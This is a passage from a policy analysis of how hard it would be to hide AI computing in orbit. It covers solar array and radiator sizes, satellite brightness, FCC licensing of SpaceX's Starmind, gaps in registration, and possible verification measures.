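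Informal pressure also works best on an operator that, like Swarm, will need more approvals later. A military with its own rockets, ground stations and budget depends very little on outsiders.

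## How large a hidden computing satellite would have to be

Even a military that has its own rockets and can ignore most penalties must collect power and get rid of heat to run a computer in orbit. Both take large flat surfaces, which are easy to observe. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of processors, somewhat less than one modern rack of AI servers uses, would need about 245 square meters of solar panels in the ideal case and probably 400 in practice. A 1-kilowatt satellite would need a hundredth of that area and could pass for an ordinary small satellite.

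### Power and heat

Sunlight near Earth carries 1,361 watts per square meter. Good solar cells convert about 30 percent of it, or 408 watts per square meter, so the array needed for a power P in watts is

array area = P / 408

Nearly all of that power ends up as heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away, but in a vacuum a satellite can only radiate it. Each side of a panel sheds

εσT⁴ watts per square meter

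where T is the panel's temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. At 300 K, a warm room's temperature, and an emissivity of 0.9, each side sheds about 413 watts per square meter. A panel that radiates from both sides therefore needs about 121 square meters for 100 kilowatts.

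| Computing power | Array, ideal | Array at 250 W/m² | Two-sided radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 2.5 m² | 4 m² | 1.2 m² |
| 10 kW | 25 m² | 40 m² | 12 m² |
| 100 kW | 245 m² | 400 m² | 121 m² |

The third column uses the output that Quartz (2026) gives for AI1, SpaceX's first design for a computing satellite. At that rate, AI1's 150-kilowatt array must cover about 600 square meters. The startup Orbital expects more power per square meter. Its 100,000 planned satellites would supply about 10 gigawatts in total, or 100 kilowatts each, from arrays the size of a tennis court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026). A tennis court covers about 260 square meters, which leaves almost no margin over the ideal figure.

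The ideal figures leave out several things that make a real satellite larger:

- *Eclipse.* In many orbits at 600 kilometers, a satellite spends up to 37 percent of its time in Earth's shadow. To run nonstop it would need batteries and an array of at least 390 square meters for 100 kilowatts.
- *Heat from Earth and the sun.* Earth's warmth would add perhaps 15 percent to the radiator even if the panel stood edge-on to the ground. Direct sunlight on the radiator would add more.
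- *Wear.* Solar cells lose efficiency over the years, so operators start with a larger array than they need.

A satellite can avoid most eclipses by flying above the line between day and night, in a dawn-dusk orbit. But it is hard to hide there, because the satellite is in full sun while the people below are in twilight and see it against a dim sky.

The radiator could also be smaller if it ran hotter. Nvidia cools its newest racks with liquid at 45°C, and a radiator at that temperature would need only about 96 square meters for 100 kilowatts. Packing the processors more tightly doesn't shrink the arrays or radiators, because their size depends on how much power the chips use. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has fit 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) into a third of their usual space for a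 launch with SpaceX in 2027.

### How bright it would look

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where lower numbers are brighter and a difference of 5 means a factor of 100. People can see objects down to about magnitude 6 in a dark sky. For a flat, matte surface of area A that faces both the sun and the observer from a distance R, the magnitude is

m = −26.7 − 2.5 log₁₀(aA / πR²)

where −26.7 is the sun's own magnitude and a is the albedo, the share of light the surface reflects. With an albedo of 20 percent and the ideal array sizes, the formula gives:

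| Computing power | At 600 km | At geostationary distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 4.2 | 13.0 |
| 10 kW | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| 100 kW | −0.8 | 8.0 |

The formula greatly overestimates the brightness of real satellites. It predicts that a 100-kilowatt satellite at 600 kilometers would outshine most stars, partly because it assumes the satellite is directly opposite the sun, where a satellite in low orbit would be in Earth's shadow. Solar arrays also face the sun, so people on the ground usually see them at a steep angle or from behind. And solar cells are dark and somewhat mirror-like, so they reflect little light and send much of it in one direction, usually away from observers.

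The best comparison is BlueBird 6, a communications satellite with a flat panel of 223 square meters, nearly the size of the ideal 100-kilowatt array. *BlueBird 6 is Fainter than Block 1 Satellites* (Mallama and Cole, 2026) reports 258 measurements of its brightness, mostly made with binoculars or the unaided eye. Its average magnitude was 3.85, or 4.32 when adjusted to a distance of 1,000 kilometers. The formula gives about 0.4 at that distance, so the satellite was almost 40 times fainter than the formula predicts.

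Brightness also depends on design. Earlier BlueBirds have panels of 64 square meters and an average magnitude of 3.30, which makes them brighter than the larger BlueBird 6. Per square meter, BlueBird 6 is 17 percent as bright as they are. Mallama and Cole think the newer satellite's antenna elements intercept more sunlight before it reaches the side that faces Earth.

An array that tracks the sun could be even fainter. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) modeled 400-kilowatt satellites with arrays of almost 1,700 square meters. The formula puts such a satellite at about magnitude −2, but in the model its ordinary reflections typically reached about magnitude 6. It briefly flared to between magnitude 2 and 4 when the array caught the sun at the right angle. These are simulations, and nobody has yet flown a satellite of that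 size and design.

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing with the FCC, says the company is aiming for magnitude 7 by shading the satellite's surfaces and turning them away from observers. If it succeeds, a 150-kilowatt satellite will be barely visible without binoculars.

Telescopes would still find it easily. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, which is surveying the southern sky, can detect stars of magnitude 24.5 in a single exposure, about 10 million times fainter than SpaceX's target. A satellite is harder to detect than a star because its light smears into a streak. But when Jangid and colleagues applied a stricter test for streaks, 91 percent of the satellites that had passed the test for stars still passed.

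Shading does not hide the heat a satellite gives off. A panel at 300 K radiates most strongly at wavelengths near 10 micrometers, many of which pass through the atmosphere, and SpaceX acknowledges that infrared telescopes can detect this radiation. An owner could insulate the side facing Earth and radiate only upward, but shedding 100 kilowatts would then require a radiator of about 242 square meters, twice the area otherwise needed. Sensors in higher orbits could still detect the heat.

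A gigawatt-scale computer would be impossible to hide. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) predicts that one with 15 square kilometers of panels would shine at magnitude −7 to −5.5, brighter than Venus. Such an array would supply roughly 4 to 6 gigawatts. Earth's shadow would not fully hide it, because moonlight could still reach it. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) estimates that an array of 16 square kilometers would reflect about 730,000 times as much light as an early Starlink satellite. The full moon is roughly 400,000 times fainter than the sun, so the array would look about as bright by moonlight alone as the Starlink satellite does in sunlight.

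### Computers in orbit so far

Most orbital computing hardware is still small. The startup Starcloud launched its first orbital data center on November 2, 2025, with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. It was about the size and weight of a dorm-room refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so this was roughly a 1-kilowatt computer. China has begun launching a constellation called Xingshidai, which Scientific American describes as a "space data center". As of June 2026, companies had launched only a few prototypes of the satellites that Jangid and colleagues modeled.

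AI1 would be more than a hundred times as powerful as Starcloud's satellite. SpaceX's *Starmind* page gives it a wingspan of 70 meters, a height of 20 meters and enough power for 120 kilowatts of computing on average, or 150 at peak. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) puts the satellites that SpaceX plans to fly at 70 to 75 meters. SpaceX aims to hold the first demonstrations in late 2027.

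SpaceX also lists 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies that AI1 will weigh only about 2 tons. That looks ambitious, mainly because of the radiators. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, so similar ones would weigh nearly 8 tons for 100 kilowatts. Lightweight carbon-fiber panels might weigh only 280 to 590 kilograms, but nobody has deployed radiators that light at the necessary scale. Until someone does, a large computing satellite will probably be heavier than SpaceX's figure suggests, and so harder to launch unnoticed.

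### What 1 and 100 kilowatts can run

With 1 kilowatt of power, an operator can run a small AI model. Starcloud's satellite answered messages using Gemma, a family of compact models that Google lets anyone download. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, take up about one byte each in a common compressed format, so the chip can hold a model of perhaps 70 billion parameters with a little memory left to run it.

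At around 100 kilowatts, the limits are much looser. Tom's Hardware reports that one of Nvidia's GB300 racks, with 72 GPUs, draws about 140 kilowatts on the ground. That is a little under 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, so 100 kilowatts would run about 50 GPUs. Each has 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of more than 14 terabytes. The largest open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) released in 2025 had about a trillion parameters and would easily fit in that memory.

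OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so it is harder to be sure whether a satellite could run them. But the first Starmind satellite will use a version of the Vera Rubin rack that Nvidia is selling to data centers on Earth. A satellite of that class could very likely run some of the strongest models of 2026 if its owner had a copy.

Training such a model in secret would be far harder. Companies train their largest models in data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts, and matching 300 megawatts would take 2,500 satellites like AI1. A hidden satellite could therefore realistically run a model trained on the ground, but not develop a new frontier model.

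A satellite's power alone doesn't determine how many AI systems it is running. A rack can work on many conversations at once, and a small model needs far less computing for each one than a large model. An inspector who measured the satellite's solar array could estimate its maximum power, and so its maximum computing, but could not tell whether it was running one large model or thousands of copies of a small one.

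### Nuclear power and distant orbits

A nuclear reactor would replace the solar array but not the radiator. If it turned a quarter of its heat into electricity, supplying 100 kilowatts would leave another 300 kilowatts of waste heat. The reactor's radiator could run much hotter than the computer's. At 500 K it would need about 47 square meters, bringing the total radiator area to around 170 square meters. That is less than half the combined area of a solar-powered satellite's array and radiator, and none of it has to face the sun.

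The satellite would be harder to see in visible light but easier to find by the infrared from its hot radiators and the gamma rays from its reactor. In the 1980s a NASA solar observatory detected gamma rays from Soviet reactor satellites, whose reactors produced only a few kilowatts of electricity. A 100-kilowatt reactor would be a major engineering project, which would be hard to keep secret before launch.

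Putting a satellite farther away is an easier way to hide it. At the moon's distance, the formula gives about magnitude 13 for a 100-kilowatt satellite, and a real one might be several magnitudes fainter. Survey telescopes could still detect it, but they would have to be pointed at it, and someone would have to recognize that it wasn't an asteroid. The owner would need bigger antennas or telescopes to exchange data with it, and each exchange would take at least two and a half seconds. That delay would hardly matter for a program that mostly ran on its own, though it would be annoying in a conversation.

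A satellite farther from the sun needs a larger solar array. At the distance of Mars, sunlight is 43 percent as strong as at Earth, so generating 100 kilowatts would take about 570 square meters.

### One large satellite or many small ones

Even the 1-kilowatt satellite would be much larger than 10 centimeters, roughly the smallest size that military radars routinely track, so its owner can't count on it going unnoticed. The owner would do better to hope that observers mistake it for something else.

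A satellite that looked like a common communications satellite could probably run a model with a trillion parameters. Starlink's V2 Mini satellites, which SpaceX has launched by the thousand, carry about 105 square meters of solar panels, and Jangid and colleagues assume that an array that size produces 25 kilowatts. That would power about a dozen GPUs in constant sunlight, or about eight in an orbit with long eclipses. Eight GPUs would have 2.3 terabytes of memory, which is probably enough for a model of that size.

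Measuring a satellite's heat would show roughly how much power it uses but not whether it uses that power for computing, because a communications satellite also turns most of its power into heat.

Smaller satellites are even less conspicuous. *Brightness Characterization and Modeling for Amazon Leo Satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's communications satellites average magnitude 6.43 at their operating altitude. If a 1-kilowatt satellite were fainter than the formula predicts by the same margin as BlueBird 6, it would be about magnitude 8 at 600 kilometers. That is fainter than Amazon's satellites and similar in brightness to many other small satellites.

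If a computer were split among many small satellites, they would have to send each other huge amounts of data, as Michigan Public (2026) notes in comparing them with a few very large ones. GPUs in a rack exchange data dozens of times faster than today's laser links between satellites can carry it. A large model spread over 100 one-kilowatt satellites would therefore run slowly, because the satellites would have to exchange data for every word it produced. Flying them close together would shorten the delay, but a tight formation attracts attention, as happened with the supposed debris 2012-048P.

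A hundred satellites could each run their own copy of a small model with little communication between them. Spreading computing across many satellites could therefore work well for evading a limit on how many AI models may run, but it would do little to help someone evade a limit on their size.

The owner would still have to launch them all. Four satellites of 25 kilowatts each could probably share one rocket, whereas a hundred small ones would take several launches or places on shared flights. On a shared flight, a broker and a launch company would handle every satellite, and either might ask to see a license. Each extra satellite also raises the chance that someone will examine one closely, and finding one might lead investigators to the rest.

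## What the cases imply for hidden computing

A large computing satellite is hard to overlook, but people who can see it may not know that it is a computer or what it is running. "Hidden" can therefore mean at least four things:

- *An undeclared satellite.* Its owner has kept it out of the official records.
- *A mislabeled satellite.* Its owner has declared it, but with a false or uninformative purpose.
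- *A hosted computer.* It belongs to one party and flies on another party's satellite.
- *An opaque computer.* Everyone knows that the satellite is a data center, but only the operator can see which programs it runs.

Radar and telescopes are good at finding undeclared satellites. They help much less with mislabeled, hosted or opaque computers, because the satellites carrying them are already visible.

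### Which records would show it

| | Undeclared satellite | Mislabeled satellite | Hosted computer | Opaque computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National license | No | Yes, with the purpose the applicant gave | The carrier, and sometimes the equipment | Yes |
| Launch manifest | Yes, but it may be secret | Yes | The carrier | Yes |
| ITU filing | No | Yes, if it uses radio | The carrier | Yes, if it uses radio |
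| UN register | No | Yes, with a vague function | The carrier | Yes |
| Tracking catalogue | Very probably | Yes | The carrier | Yes |
| Closest precedent | PROWLER | American reconnaissance satellite of August 2013 | Germany's Rubin payloads | Starcloud's first satellite |

PROWLER is the closest match for an undeclared satellite because the United States apparently never acknowledged it and left it out of the public catalogue. Kosmos-2600 is a weaker match because Russia has told the UN that it won't report such satellites. Swarm is weaker still because it had applied for a license and identified the rocket it would use.

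When the United States registered its 2013 reconnaissance satellite, it gave a function that would also fit a weather satellite. In a bolder case, a maneuvering spacecraft was listed as debris. Amateurs were able to expose it because it had kept formation for six years, which a real fragment could not have done. Observers would have no such clue to a computer inside a communications satellite.

The Rubin experiments were not secret, so they show only that equipment can fly on someone else's hardware without an entry of its own. McDowell's table of unregistered satellites does not list the equipment aboard them, so it would not normally include a concealed hosted computer.

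Starcloud's satellite is a mild example of an opaque computer. Outsiders know that it ran Google's Gemma model, presumably because the company chose to publicize it. They could not have learned this from any of the five records.

### What SpaceX asked for and what the FCC decided

The largest opaque computer now planned is Starmind, SpaceX's constellation of up to a million computing satellites. SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the rules the company wanted waived, including those on launch deadlines, the bond, and some technical details about radio beams and orbital planes. SpaceX did not ask to be excused from describing its processors, probably because the FCC's forms don't require a description.

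The FCC approved most of the plan on November 25 in order DA-26-1273. *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, on the technology news site CircleID, describes the main conditions. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) compares some of them with the application.

| Subject | What SpaceX asked for | What the FCC decided |
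|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 1 million satellites | Up to 1 million satellites |
| Altitude | 500–2,000 km | 500–1,002 km |
| Radio | 18.3–19.3 GHz down, 28.6–29.1 GHz up | 18.8–19.3 GHz down, 28.6–29.1 GHz up, for backup and emergencies only |
| Launch deadlines | An exemption | Four deadlines, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Disposal | Alternatives to re-entry for some satellites | Decision deferred |
| Computing | Nothing | No reported condition |

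SpaceX must also coordinate with other satellite operators, stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference, and report to the FCC twice a year. The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. CircleID, EconoTimes and SpacePolicyOnline describe no conditions on what the satellites compute, how much they compute, or for whom.

The objectors, including Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, were mostly worried about interference, crowding, debris and damage to astronomy. The Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) reached the FCC in March, and SpacePolicyOnline reports that the foundation wanted a review that included launches, re-entries and the night sky. Someone may have asked what the computers would run, but SpaceX's reply to the objectors has no section on that question.

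### What the FCC put outside its jurisdiction

In the Starmind order, the FCC ruled that any effects on the environment or astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. It had explained those limits more fully in July, when it licensed Eärendil-1, a test satellite with a steerable mirror 18 meters wide. The startup Reflect Orbital wants to use such mirrors to light places on the ground at night. More than 1,800 people wrote to the agency, mostly about the mirror and the company's plans for it.

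The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) states that the agency's power to license satellites does not automatically cover everything they do in orbit. The FCC's Space Bureau reviewed Eärendil-1's radio and debris plan, but held that it had no power to regulate the effects of light reflected by the satellite's mirror. The same reasoning would probably put a satellite's processors outside the FCC's power too, although the Bureau limited its finding to the mirror.

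The Communications Act covers equipment and services "incidental to" a radio transmission. A lawyer might argue that this includes an onboard computer, but on a data-center satellite the radio is incidental to the computer. The Bureau also cited *American Library Association v. FCC*, a 2005 decision in which a federal appeals court stopped the agency from regulating the internal design of digital televisions. A rule about the chips inside a satellite could fail for a similar reason.

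Randolph (2026) concluded in *U.S. approval of giant 'space mirror' satellite alarms astronomers* that the ruling leaves nobody responsible for light pollution from satellites. The American Astronomical Society made much the same complaint about Starmind. Computing seems likely to fall into the same gap unless Congress gives the Commerce Department or another agency power over it.

The FCC counted the computing in SpaceX's favor. According to EconoTimes, the agency said that the project could attract investment and support American leadership in AI. Yet it apparently placed no condition on the computing. This is lopsided, but it follows from the Communications Act, which directs the FCC to encourage new technology and gives it no general power over what a spacecraft does.

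Szondy describes Starmind as a way to "sidestep the physical and regulatory limitations of terrestrial facilities". These are probably limitations on building data centers, since SpaceX's application cited shortages of power and land and the difficulty of cooling. The company has no limit on AI copies to escape yet.

However, anyone drafting such a limit should consider SpaceX's argument to the FCC that the main US law on environmental reviews does not apply to operations in orbit. SpaceX said the law excludes decisions whose effects fall entirely outside US jurisdiction, and cited the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation in support. Even so, Congress could regulate the computers aboard satellites on the US registry, because Article VIII of the same treaty gives the United States jurisdiction over those satellites. It would still be safer to write the limit so that it explicitly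 covers satellites than to leave a court to decide whether a limit written for buildings also applies to them.

### What a perfect registration would show

If the United States registered a Starmind satellite the day after launch, with every item correct, the entry under "general function" might be "computing" or "orbital data center".

A registry entry can meet the Registration Convention in full without showing whether the satellite forecasts the weather, answers customers' questions, or runs thousands of digital minds.

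SpaceX plans different versions of the hardware for different orbits, so even a complete list would not give the constellation's total computing power. If every satellite matched the 120 kilowatts that SpaceX gives for its first design, a million would supply 120 gigawatts, but the real figure could be well above or below that.

The number of entries would itself be a problem. To meet the FCC's deadlines, SpaceX would have to go from 100,000 satellites in November 2035 to 500,000 three years later. That is about 133,000 a year, or 50 times the record number that all states registered in 2025. The United States could probably keep up, because a government can report many satellites in one note, but anyone looking for an unusual satellite would have to search a very long list of nearly identical entries.

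Outsiders should know much more about where Starmind's satellites are than about which programs they run. SpaceX says that about once an hour it shares precise predictions of where its satellites will be. According to an FCC news release (2026), the agency's new licensing rules require satellite operators to share space situational awareness data, which covers where objects are and where they are going.

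### What the known cases support

Several past cases give some reason to expect hidden computers. Swarm launched satellites after a regulator refused permission, Russia has stopped declaring a whole class of satellites, and the United States has concealed at least a few spacecraft. But most missing registrations had innocent or bureaucratic causes, observers eventually saw nearly all of these satellites, and the FCC caught Swarm within two months.

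Swarm is a poor guide to companies that want to stay hidden, because it had already told the FCC almost everything about its launch. Russia's refusal is more relevant, since a state that joined an agreement to limit computing could similarly declare its military computers exempt. Other governments would know the satellites existed and would have to decide whether the breach was worth a confrontation.

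The evidence that most omissions were accidental is good, but it comes from a system in which states gain little by omitting a satellite. Under a strict limit on AI, an undeclared computer could be very valuable. States are eager to file with the ITU, where a filing is valuable, which suggests that incentives strongly affect what they report.

McDowell and his colleagues found 20 probably deliberate omissions among 7,575 payloads. That rate, equivalent to about 2,600 in a million, is of very little use for estimating how many satellites Starmind might hide, because Starmind's satellites would all belong to one company under one license, while the 20 omissions include failed Soviet planetary probes.

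The past cases show how owners hide things more reliably than how often they do. They offer little evidence that someone could keep a large computer in low orbit without anybody noticing the satellite, but much stronger evidence that the owner would describe it misleadingly. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all described military satellites to the UN in terms that hid the satellites' purpose, and none was penalized for it. A government with a secret computer in orbit would probably do the same.

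### Cases that nobody has discovered

All these counts share a weakness, which is that they include only the cases somebody discovered. If observers discover a share *d* of all hidden satellites, then

true number = known number / d

With 20 known cases, the true number would be about 21 if *d* were 95 percent, and 200 if it were 10 percent. The known cases alone can't show which is right.

Recent counts are probably also too low. A study published in 1995 could not have included PROWLER, which nobody outside government had yet noticed, and a study published today could be missing satellites from the past decade for the same reason.

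*d* is probably high for large undeclared satellites in low orbit, because launches are very hard to conceal and a big solar array is bright. No similar physical reason applies to mislabeled satellites and hosted computers. Outsiders would probably need a leak, a careless announcement or odd behavior in orbit to detect the computing.

The lack of known cases is good evidence that there are no large undeclared satellites, but poor evidence that there are no mislabeled ones, because outsiders are much less likely to discover a mislabeled satellite. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a mislabeled computer is already in orbit. If outsiders had a 5 percent chance of discovering it, the lack of known cases should lower that estimate only to about 9.5 percent. If they had a 95 percent chance, it should lower the estimate to about half a percent.

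Researchers could use an independent survey to estimate how many objects everyone has missed. Suppose a radar finds 90 large objects in some region, a telescope finds 80, and 72 of these are the same objects. The radar found 72 of the telescope's 80, or 90 percent. If it also found 90 percent of all the large objects in the region, there are about 100 in total. The radar and telescope together found 98, so both missed about two.

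The estimate works only if objects that are hard for one instrument to detect are not also hard for the other. A dark, distant satellite is hard for both to detect, so the estimate would probably be too low. The two lists also have to come from separate observations, which rules out comparing CelesTrak with McDowell's catalogue.

The Indian telescope survey described earlier was closer to what is needed, but it could not follow the 40 objects it failed to match. A better survey would have a second telescope ready to follow each unmatched object long enough to determine its orbit. It could concentrate on bright objects, which would take far less work than accounting for every fragment.

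A sky survey would not find mislabeled satellites or hosted computers, because they would match the catalogue. Inspectors would have to examine a random sample of satellites instead. If they examined 300 and found no undeclared computer, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of satellites had one. Randolph counts more than 14,500 active satellites, so up to about 145 could still have an undeclared computer.

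Inspectors can't open satellites already in orbit, so they would have to sample satellites awaiting launch. Governments with something to hide would presumably refuse to take part, so the sample would again leave out the cases that matter most.

### Counting satellites and counting programs

Even a complete and honest list of computing satellites would not tell anyone how many AI systems were running on them. A satellite with 100 kilowatts of processors might have about 14,400 gigabytes of memory, going by the estimate in the previous section. If each parameter takes up one byte, it could hold very different numbers of programs:

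| Size of each program | Memory per copy | Copies that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 14 |
| 70 billion parameters | 70 GB | About 200 |
| 7 billion parameters | 7 GB | About 2,000 |

The table leaves out the working memory each running copy needs, so the real numbers would be somewhat lower. But an outside observer who had measured the solar panels exactly would still be uncertain about the number of copies by a factor of more than 100.

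It is also unclear what to count. One copy of a model can work on dozens of conversations at once. If the limit is on digital minds, lawmakers would have to decide whether that copy is one mind or dozens, and philosophers disagree. Programs can also start and stop within seconds, so an inspector's count might be out of date before it was finished.

Data centers on Earth pose the same problems, but an inspector can't visit a satellite in orbit and has to rely on the operator for anything that can't be inferred from its size and heat.

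A limit on computing power would be much easier to check than a limit on the number of programs, because solar panels and radiators restrict what a satellite can run. But it would be a crude substitute. To guarantee that no more than 1,000 of the smallest programs in the table could run at once, a government would have to allow only half the capacity of one 100-kilowatt satellite. A limit loose enough for ordinary business would leave room for millions of programs. A hardware limit therefore suits worries about the power of the largest systems better than worries about the number of minds.

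### Ways to close the gap

Regulators and companies already use versions of four measures that could help. They developed these measures mainly to address safety, radio interference and liability, so applying them to computing would extend current practice.

A country could list hosted payloads, meaning equipment its companies own on foreign satellites, in the kind of supplementary registry a few states already keep. The cost would be small, and the carrier's State of registry would keep its jurisdiction, which should reduce objections about sovereignty. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a government that has put sensitive equipment on a commercial satellite will not want to announce it.

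In its July 2026 overhaul of satellite licensing, the FCC explicitly allowed for hosted space stations and asked for comments on how to handle them. This may improve American records of hosted equipment. But the FCC defines a space station as transmitters and receivers, so a hosted computer that used the host spacecraft's radio might not need its own license.

A state could declare a satellite's computing capacity by adding one line to its entry in the UN register, giving either the power available to the processors or the number and type of chips. The Registration Convention already permits this, so willing states could start without amending it. Outsiders could compare the declared figure with the size of the solar array, which would expose a gross understatement if the satellite were known to be a data center.

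Companies might object that their capacity is a commercial secret. That objection would not be very convincing from SpaceX, which advertises the power of its first design on its website. Militaries have a stronger objection, because disclosing processing power could reveal what a surveillance satellite can do. They would very likely insist on an exemption, and a company could then ask for its computers to be treated as military.

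In the United States, the FCC's new rules require much less technical narrative from applicants and rely more on their certifications. The agency calls its approach "default to yes", with closer review in seven situations, such as foreign ownership or a request for a waiver. An unusual payload is not one of the seven. The rules also include a framework under which other federal agencies could handle part of a review. An agency with expertise in AI might use it if Congress first gave that agency requirements to enforce.

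**Checks before launch.** An inspector can count a satellite's processors while it is on the ground. Braun and Sims propose requiring proof of approval before a satellite leaves the country, which would be a natural point for such a check. The inspector would learn what the satellite could run, but not which programs it would run, because the operator can send up new ones later.

The cost of inspections is a serious objection at Starmind's scale. At 133,000 satellites a year, inspectors would have to clear about 365 every day. They could examine a random sample instead, which works fairly well when one factory makes thousands of copies of the same design.

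Sovereignty is a harder problem. India had no duty to check Swarm's American license, and Russia and China would be unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to a military launch site. The Outer Space Treaty allows states to visit each other's stations on the moon, but not to inspect each other's satellites in orbit or rockets on the ground.

SpaceX already has to report to the FCC on Starmind twice a year. A future law could require these reports to include the number of working processors, the power they use and the number of AI systems they run. The extra paperwork would cost little compared with the constellation.

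The reports would depend on the operator's honesty, and an operator that rents out processors may not know exactly what its customers run. But Starmind's traffic will reach the ground through Starlink's stations, and the company and its staff are in the United States, so a court could order them to produce records or answer questions. A regulator could learn more this way than from any telescope, if Congress has passed a law for it to enforce.

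A government that launches its own satellites could refuse all four measures, as Russia has refused registration. The measures would work best on companies like SpaceX, whose satellites are also the easiest to find.
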